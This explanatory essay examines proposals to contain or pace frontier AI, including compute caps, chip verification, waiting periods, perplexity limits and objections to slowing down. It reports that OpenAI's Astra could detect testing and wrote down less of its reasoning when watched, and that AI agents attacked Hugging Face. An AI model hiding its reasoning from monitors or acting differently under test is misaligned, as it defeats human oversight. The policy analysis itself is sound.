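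The two plans differ in how they would cope with cheating. Under Plan A, the members would keep their chips and continue to run advanced AI under supervision. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage, because everyone else would have far more. A stricter version of Plan S would dismantle the industry that makes AI chips. That would make a large violation much harder to start, but the same 100,000 chips might then give their owner a decisive advantage. But Plan A would leave an enormous stock of hardware in place, which companies could switch back to research almost immediately if the agreement collapsed.

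### What inspectors could check today

How much verification a limit needs depends mainly on how low it is. Suppose someone hides 1,000 H100 chips and runs them at 40% of their top speed, which is realistic for training. The time needed to exceed each limit would then vary widely.

| Limit on training | Where it comes from | Time for 1,000 hidden H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues' draft agreement | About one month |
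| 10^25 FLOP | The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill | About nine and a half months |
| 10^27 FLOP | Aguirre's cap | About 79 years |

A cheat would need nearly 80,000 chips to break Aguirre's cap within a year. Those chips would draw more than 50 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes, and satellites and electricity records could probably reveal a site of that size. The 1,000 chips that could break the draft agreement in a month would draw less than a megawatt before cooling, a load that a factory could easily hide. This is also why Scher and colleagues set their limit on undeclared clusters as low as 16 chips, which would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The strictest limits would contain AI best, but they require inspectors to account for almost every advanced chip in the world.

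Some of the tools needed to enforce a limit already exist. Companies can count their training compute, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify regulators of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Chip makers know how many chips they have produced and whom they sold them to. But they have sold millions, and some of those have passed through resellers and smugglers. Nobody has a complete register of where the chips are. An agreement could cover new chips from the day it began, but finding the old ones might take years.

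Locating a chip is possible in principle because nothing travels faster than light. An inspector's computer sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a key that only it holds. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the inspector's computer. Networks are slower than light, so the real distance is usually much shorter. Nvidia announced optional software in late 2025 that can help data-centre operators confirm where their chips are. To enforce a treaty, the check would have to be compulsory and work even if the operator tried to defeat it.

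Aguirre describes several more ambitious controls. A chip could connect only to chips on an approved list, which would prevent people from assembling large clusters. It could also stop working unless its licence was regularly renewed, or produce a cryptographic record of the code, data and computing that went into a model. He points out that phones already have comparable security features, that Apple can lock a stolen phone remotely, and that the relevant AI chips contain enough hardware for a first version.

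That is probably too optimistic for a treaty between great powers. The chips would have to withstand a government that owns them and can take them apart in a laboratory, which is harder than protecting a phone from a thief. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that companies and governments were already piloting some ways of governing AI through its hardware, but that others still needed fundamental research. They also warned that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and centralise power. For the next few years, a serious agreement would probably need inspectors in the data centres and seals on the equipment, as well as controls built into the chips.

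Even if inspectors found every chip, they would still have to determine what each was being used for. This was easier when training a model looked quite different from running it. But in reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into generating the model's own attempts at problems, which is much the same work as answering customers' requests. A rule that allowed computing only for serving customers would therefore require evidence that the customers existed, such as audited sales or samples of real traffic. Regulators could get this evidence much more easily from a publicly listed American company than from a foreign defence ministry.

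A ban on research would be the hardest part to check, since someone can develop a better algorithm on a whiteboard and test it on a few legal chips. Governments could interview leading researchers and track what they publish and whether they stop, as intelligence services once did with nuclear physicists. They could also reward and protect whistleblowers. Governments would probably find a programme that employed hundreds of people this way, because one of them might talk, but would easily miss a group of five.

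## Would slower development with safeguards be enough?

Pacing is less drastic than a ban because developers could keep building more capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and many of their employees now support some form of it, but there is no agreement on what should determine the pace.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's five principles

In late July 2026, employees of every leading American AI company signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter gathered more than 1,300 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it, according to Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*.

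The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, think the letter depends on three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, automating it would be very risky, and the option to slow down is a good answer to that risk. They find good evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues are less sure that automation would make AI's abilities grow much faster or be severely dangerous.

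In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI development should slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes even an extra year or two of alignment work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

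His September plan had three steps. First, companies would admit outside evaluators, from groups such as METR, and give them roughly the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

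On 30 November, Amodei turned part of this plan into an outline for American legislation, with five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and audit.** Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
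3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have.
4. **A waiting period.** For 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. **Capability thresholds.** The government can block the training or use of models that pass certain levels of ability unless safety and security have improved to match.

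The first and third principles mostly produce information, and Zvi Mowshowitz doubts how much of it anyone could rely on. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that a company could easily write a risk report that satisfies the rules and reveals little. He points out that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's law and another for its own use. He also thinks companies have fallen short of their promise to give evaluators employee-like access, because it would expose their trade secrets.

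The waiting period is more concrete, but its effect depends heavily on the meaning of "significantly more capable". If a company improves its model slightly every two weeks, no single update might count as significant, even though together they would amount to a new generation. The law would need to require a comparison between each model and the last one that completed the waiting period.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

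On the same day as Amodei's outline, OpenAI published a proposal by Altman and Brockman, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want a limit on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and as people's abilities grow. Developers would also have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. To pass the first, they would mainly have to show that they could still monitor their models.

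OpenAI did not say how far above people the limit should be. In a post that NDTV Profit quoted, Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. The company did suggest using perplexity alongside other tests to measure this. Pachocki had made the case for perplexity eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Language models work through text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

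log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that was always certain of the correct token would score 0, so lower is better. A model that gave one correct token a probability of 50% and the next 25% would score (0.69 + 1.39)/2 = 1.04.

The table shows the scores Pachocki published. The percentages are those scores converted into the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model assigns to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

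| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki links to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Small changes in the score have come with very large changes in ability, and Pachocki says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He therefore proposes a first limit that developers would agree not to cross until they reached a specific milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

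The scores are hard to compare between laboratories because each tests its models on different text and trains them on a different mixture of data. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, and an equally intelligent rival model might do worse on that code because it had seen less code like it. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Measuring predictions per character would correct for the differences in tokens but not for those in training data. Pachocki thinks companies could find a fair comparison if they were more open with one another.

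A shared test would still cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without improving their perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have permitted most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. Perplexity also doesn't measure the intelligence of people and machines on the same scale. Most people would be very bad at guessing the next token of OpenAI's code, but that doesn't make them less intelligent than GPT-3.5.

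Perplexity has one advantage over the computing caps in most proposals for a hard limit. It reflects the improvement when a better algorithm produces a better predictor from the same hardware, which a count of operations would miss. Perplexity is therefore a useful warning sign, but it would leave out too much to serve as a legal ceiling.

### What companies have done voluntarily

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August while it strengthened its controls, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company says its broader pause in September had "a real competitive cost", and cites this as a reason for shared standards.

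These were real sacrifices, but OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that, after the August pause, safety testers found that Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. Rodriguez also notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

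Anthropic has moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its security by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others are due to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) (roughly, "Anthropic's chief proposes limits on training models").

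Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period, during which it won't use a new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. It can still use the model for alignment and security work. The waiting period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone, presumably because a company that waited alone for three months would fall behind.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that the company decides for itself which research counts as safety work. It also notes that Anthropic's share prospectus disclosed the delay in October, as a risk to investors, a month before Amodei presented it as an example for the industry, and that the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. It accepts that the delay happened, since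 a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. The complaint about verification is fair, although embedded evaluators could address much of it if they had enough access to see when training starts and which models researchers use.

### What the law already requires

The European Union has the strongest existing powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risks. The developer must test the model, protect it against theft, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself, order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

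This is fairly close to Amodei's second principle, but the Commission's powers apply mainly to models that reach the European market. They hardly affect a model that an American company uses only for its own research, which is the use that pacing is meant to slow.

The American state laws are weaker. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. A violation can cost up to $1 million. Over the summer, Anthropic was earning that much about every eight minutes, at a rate of $65 billion a year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar disclosure rules. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* classes both as transparency measures, along with SB 315 in Illinois. Such rules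 help outsiders see what companies are doing but don't limit how fast they develop AI.

Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company breaking such promises could endanger the public.

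OpenAI and Anthropic had both proposed binding federal rules in June. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would make large developers test for a set list of catastrophic risks and answer to an agency with the power to act on the results. The Decoder reports that it would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that OpenAI's version is much more specific about pre-emption (federal law overriding state laws) than about how to measure risk or set thresholds. Under such a law, companies could escape state rules long before the federal ones worked. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply.

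### How much time would the measures buy?

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have estimated how much several of these measures would delay the arrival of what they call a "superhuman AI researcher", which would fully automate AI research, and of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a rougher estimate for a cap on the share of a company's computing that goes to AI capabilities research.

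| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
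| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| Research capped at 15% of computing | Rapid self-improvement by AI | About a year |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. When pretraining starts in January, it can use whatever the company has learned since November. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this delay.

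A waiting period works differently. It slows progress proportionally more when AI is improving faster, which is when people would most need the time. Suppose, in a simplified example, that each new model makes research twice as fast, so that four successive advances take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. Now add a wait of 75 days, or 2.5 months, before the company can use each new model for research. It keeps working with the previous model at half the speed, so each wait delays the next advance by 1.25 months. The advances then take 12, 7.25, 4.25 and 2.75 months. The second takes about a fifth longer than before, but the fourth takes over 80% longer.

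Lifland's estimates generously assume that the longer waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, not only to significantly better models. The figures for the 14-day wait also assume that it lasts throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, although Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

Lifland's figures are all medians from wide distributions, and he considers the estimate for the longer waiting period highly uncertain. They also come from a model in which AI already contributes a great deal to research. If it contributes less, withholding the newest AI model will delay progress even less, but there will also be less acceleration to worry about. The ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the number of weeks, because withholding the best research tool would plausibly slow a company more than postponing one training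 run while the research continues.

Even if the estimates are too low by half, the proposed waiting period would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Most of that time would have to come from the agency lengthening the wait, or from the government blocking models under his second and fifth principles. How much his plan would slow AI therefore depends on decisions he leaves to officials.

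### Safeguard thresholds or caps on research

Amodei would let development continue as long as safeguards kept up with capability. The AI Futures Project would limit research computing immediately, whatever safeguards a company had. Larsen and Dean illustrate this with a company that uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. The limit cuts capabilities research to 19%, raises the share for customers to 51%, and leaves more computing for safety work.

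An advantage of a threshold is that it targets the danger itself. Companies would have a reason to look for better ways to monitor their models, because finding one would let them proceed. A cap would slow careful and careless companies equally, and it would delay useful models even if they turned out to be harmless.

But someone has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and Lifland doubts anyone can do that reliably yet. OpenAI's testers could not tell whether Astra was safe, and a threshold would have required the government to decide on that evidence. Lifland still wants the government to have the power to block models, since he thinks companies are worse placed to weigh the risks of their own products. A cap on computing avoids the question because an auditor can measure computing use without knowing whether a model is dangerous.

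A cap on research computing also loses its effect as companies buy more chips. Cutting research from 64% of a company's computing to 15% leaves less than a quarter of the original amount, but if the company's total computing tripled each year, research would return to its original level in about 16 months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers a simple model in which halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon. By that reasoning, a cap set as a fixed share would cause only one delay, and slowing growth permanently would require a share that keeps shrinking or a limit on total computing. However, the model assumes that better algorithms require computing for experiments, which the paper acknowledges is contestable.

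In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) rate compute caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally have both, because a cap acts immediately and a waiting period matters more later. They were responding to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who would rather block the internal use of new models than reallocate computing. Fist, Khan and colleagues take a middle position. They would first decide what level of automated research is too risky, and shift resources away from the most dangerous work only if companies passed that level. This would avoid slowing harmless progress, but it depends on regulators noticing in time, which could be difficult if progress sped up suddenly.

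Either approach would need a reliable account of what companies do with their chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) notes that a company could evade a waiting period by running its new model on unmonitored chips. In Larsen and Dean's scheme, a company would log each job on its chips, recording how long it ran, who started it, and which model and data it used, and auditors would check the log against the hardware. They admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allowed.

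Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how much time safety work needs. Amodei seems to think that a year or two, gained mostly through American rules, could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks it would take many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, and that the United States can't slow down for that long without an agreement with China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so the article concludes that limits on American research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. A delay of several months, perhaps even a year, therefore looks feasible without an agreement with China,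 but not the many years Lifland thinks are needed.

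## What are the objections to containment?

A slowdown lasting many years would need China's agreement, and many opponents of containment doubt that China would give it or keep to it. Others expect limits to give too few people too much power, cause deaths by delaying cures, or make AI more dangerous once the limits end. A few would welcome a world in which machines had made human work, or even humanity, unnecessary. Most of these objections apply even if general AI is near.

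### Would rivals stop?

Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason is that authoritarian states must not build AI before democracies do. If the United States stopped and China did not, the world would get the same dangerous systems a little later, from a government that no independent court or free election can restrain. In September, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Amodei urged democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" by withholding advanced chips and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models.

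The Trump administration opposes even the slower pace that Amodei wants. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports Trump's argument that the United States must keep its lead because "whoever wins AI wins". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that a limit would restrict, has opposed Amodei's warnings since at least June 2025, when he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. Huang also wants to sell more chips to China, and NDTV reports that Trump has been open to selling Nvidia's H200 there. Such sales are hard to reconcile with the claim that America can't give up a few months of its lead.

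How much time America can spare depends on where its lead comes from. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk, but Chinese developers make up part of the difference by training on the answers of American models. One campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges. In *America First*, mtslive suggests that a slowdown in the United States alone might therefore slow both countries, but admits this is speculation.

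Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has nine times as much computing as China. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart and could therefore do research about 1.9 times as fast (the square root of 3.5). It could match the Chinese company's speed with less than a third of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers. China is unlikely to close the hardware gap soon. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* cites a forecast that Huawei will have 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

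Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its computing and America could not. If four American companies shared the nine units equally and a single Chinese project had one unit, each company would have 2.25 times as much computing as the Chinese project. It could then move only a little over half of its research chips to other work before falling behind. A spy who stole a model's weights could also erase the lead overnight. Parrack thinks a slower pace would help by giving companies more time to improve their security.

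Some writers doubt supporters' claims about the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American companies have used fear of China to resist regulation since at least 2018, when Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh those, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

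Bauschard's last question matters because a race makes sense only if the winner can keep control of the AI it builds. Martin says in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that American companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do. If Aguirre is right that the winner would soon lose control, the governments mainly need to convince each other of that. But if either government thinks it has a good chance of keeping control, it may still race.

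Lifland wants to pause partly to show China that America is serious. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried something similar in late 1958, when they stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the three countries did not sign a treaty until 1963, when they agreed to stop all tests except underground ones. So a pause can lead to an agreement, but this pause broke down first. The agreement also took almost five years, and America's lead in AI is probably less than a year.

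*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports that Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, thinks an agreement never to build superintelligence is more plausible than people assume. People now have to extrapolate to see the danger, but if progress is gradual, they will eventually be able to see it in the systems they already have. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is far less than a treaty, but it would let the two governments share such evidence. The objection about rivals is therefore strong against a long American halt with no agreement, but fairly weak against a slowdown of several months or a serious attempt to negotiate.

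### Would limits concentrate power?

Whoever enforces a limit gains power over everyone else. Under Aguirre's scheme, officials would regularly renew each large cluster's permission to run, so a corrupt government could shut down an opponent's company by refusing to renew it. Nvidia's head of security, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that building kill switches into chips would give hackers a way to disable the chips.

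The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds that a pause might exempt national security work. AI development would then move from companies to the armed forces, with less public oversight and a greater risk that someone would use AI in a coup. A worldwide ban could avoid that exemption, but it would need a strong international authority. If that authority became oppressive or refused to lift the ban, nobody could continue the work elsewhere.

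Critics also accuse leading companies of wanting rules that shut out competitors. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, made this accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back, partly through "regulatory monopolies".

Compliance costs are the simplest way containment could reduce competition. If an audit and a safety case cost $20 million a year, a company with $65 billion in revenue would spend about 0.03% of it on them, while one with $50 million would spend 40%. mtslive thinks governments should prepare the tools for a slowdown early, partly because rushed rules might leave the market to a few firms.

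It is harder to show that the companies want this. Alberto mentions the suspicion that Amodei's essay was marketing for Anthropic's share offering, but Martin points out that investors generally dislike a slowdown, and AI stocks fell after the essay appeared. A company that is ahead might still gain from slowing everyone down, even if it sincerely believes the risks are serious, but voters can judge the rules without knowing its motive.

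The effect on competition depends on the rule. An expensive licence would protect the largest companies, but a ceiling on capability would restrict them first, because no other company is close to it. Competitors could then catch up and compete on price. A threshold based on revenue or research spending, like the one in Anthropic's proposal for federal law, would spare small companies the cost of compliance.

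Doing nothing could also concentrate power. Ord points out that when progress is steady, a laboratory that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. But if AI begins to improve itself quickly, the first laboratory to benefit could gain a lead equivalent to many years. Kumari reports that Altman also warned of too much power in the hands of one person or company. Governments are in some ways more dangerous than companies because they have armies, but democracies have established ways to restrain officials, such as courts and elections. The risk of abuse seems a good reason for any limit to have an expiry date and a right of appeal, and to apply to the military too. This objection is strongest against permanent worldwide controls.

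### How many lives would delay cost?

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, many people would die for each day it was delayed. Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* led many people to worry about AI, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If all goes well, superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy as long as

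(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, but the result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33% (1 − 40/60).

People could also wait for safety research to reduce the risk. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe today, r the rate at which that chance falls, m₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The wait that maximises life expectancy is

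t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table applies it to several levels of risk.

| Chance of catastrophe if launched now | Best wait if risk falls 10% a year | Best wait if risk falls 50% a year | Best wait if risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
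| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| *Risk that remains after any wait* | *19%* | *3.4%* | *1.0%* |

In the model, waiting stops being worthwhile roughly when another year would reduce the chance of catastrophe by less than the share of people who would die that year. If safety research is slow, the best choice by this rule is to launch the AI with a 19% chance of killing everyone.

This simple model exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year, but the current 170,000 deaths a day amount to 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people. Most people are far from old age, so the death rate among those now alive will rise mainly in later decades. At the current rate, the formula's acceptable risk falls from 19% to about 6% in the first column and from 3.4% to about 1% in the second.

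Simply counting deaths leads to a similar conclusion. Even if superintelligence would prevent every death from its first day, delaying it by a year would lose as many lives as a 0.76% chance of killing everyone. The two-month delay that Lifland expects from a longer waiting period would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by about an eighth of a percentage point. The ten-year delay in *AI 2040* would have to reduce it by about eight points. People who think the risk is 20% or more could easily accept either delay, while someone who puts it at 1% should reject the ten-year one.

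Bostrom also tries more complicated assumptions. If people care less about the distant future, or value their next ten years more than ten years a millennium from now, the best delay before launch usually gets longer. If life after superintelligence would be much better, the delay gets shorter. People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less time to wait for it, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours launching sooner.

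All of these calculations count only people alive today. If future generations also matter, extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now living, and Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays could then be justified. But waiting has its own risks, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, accounted for these dangers and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few per cent. He also found that people who cared only about their own survival should accept even more risk, which is worrying if such people run AI companies.

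In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom ignores what people want. He suspects that most people would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for a thousand-year life, and he thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the paper's moral standpoint as the whole truth, but thinks it deserves some weight. Haggstrom's appeal to consent is hard to answer, although a healthy student and a patient with months to live would probably have very different opinions.

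The paper does recommend a brief pause before full deployment, because Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months after developers have a general AI they can study. He recommends moving quickly until they have one, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is quite close to what Amodei wants now. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, still thinks an extra year or two for safety work would be worth having.

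A slowdown would also leave existing AI available for medicine. Aguirre's Tool AI, for example, would still help biologists design drugs, and clinical trials take years no matter how capable the designer is. The economic cost might come sooner. Martin cites a projection that investment in AI could reach 2.5% of American GDP next year, so a sudden halt could cause a recession. A gradual slowdown announced in advance would presumably do less damage.

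### Would progress jump when a pause ended?

A ban on training new models doesn't stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding better algorithms. Suppose the computing used for training and the efficiency of algorithms would each triple every year, a combined ninefold gain. If both trends continued during a two-year ban, the first model after it could use the equivalent of 81 times as much computing as the last one before it, and people would have no experience with the models in between. Bostrom thinks such a jump could be riskier than steady progress. In the extreme case, a pause might last until dangerous AI could run on ordinary consumer hardware, and then nobody could enforce the pause.

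However, the pause would not make AI more capable than it would otherwise have been, since developers would have 81 times the effective computing after two years either way. The pause replaces two years of gradual change with two years of preparation and then a sudden change. Whether that is better depends on what people learn during the pause. Amodei thinks researchers still have an enormous amount to learn from today's models, which favours a pause. But some faults might appear only in more capable models, and researchers would encounter all of those at once.

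Governments could reduce the jump by lifting the limit in steps, for example by allowing one ninefold increase a year and testing the models at each stage. The pressure to skip steps would be strong, since companies would already own the hardware. Governments could also limit what accumulates by restricting both chips and research, as the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would do.

Caps on research computing are especially easy to reverse, because companies keep their chips and can switch them back to research. A company that had cut research from 64% to 15% of its computing could multiply its research computing by 4.3 the day the cap ended. Progress would jump most if AI agents did the research.

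Limits on release would create a jump in capability that is less visible to outsiders. mtslive points out that slower public releases need not mean much slower progress inside the companies. The public and the government could then be surprised by models that a few hundred employees had been using for months. Evaluators embedded in the companies would help if they could tell the government what they saw.

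This objection applies more to how a pause should end than to whether one should begin. It is strongest against a pause with a fixed end date and no plan for what follows.

### Is resilience better than restriction?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society gradually, would prepare society to withstand harm instead of limiting who may build AI. Since nobody knows which risks will be serious, they favour measures that would help in many possible futures, such as better defences against hackers, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory incident reporting and more technical experts in government.

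They think restrictions would make society more fragile. As the cost of building a capable model falls, more people can build one, so a government needs ever harsher methods to keep their number small. If it succeeds, thousands of businesses come to depend on the same few models, and one fault or successful attack can affect them all. Fewer outside researchers can look for such faults. A society that relies on keeping dangerous AI away from criminals may also neglect its other defences, leaving it poorly protected when a model leaks.

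Defences outside the model can also use information that the model lacks. A model that writes a persuasive email can't determine whether its user wants the email to sell shoes or steal passwords. An email provider can detect that the same message has gone to a million strangers and links to a fake bank website, so it can block the message whichever model wrote it.

Software security is a good test of this approach, because defenders can use the same AI as attackers. Amodei argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved that the most capable models pose real risks to cybersecurity. But a model that can find a flaw in a program can also help the program's owner fix it, and one fix can protect millions of computers. Anthropic fixed security issues during its training delay, which shows how much defenders can do when they have time and good tools.

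Resilience still benefits from some restrictions on access to new models. Hospitals and small firms often install updates months late, so defenders need access to a new model before attackers do, as with OpenAI's restrictions on Astra. If everyone could use each new model on its first day, attackers could exploit faults faster than people could repair them.

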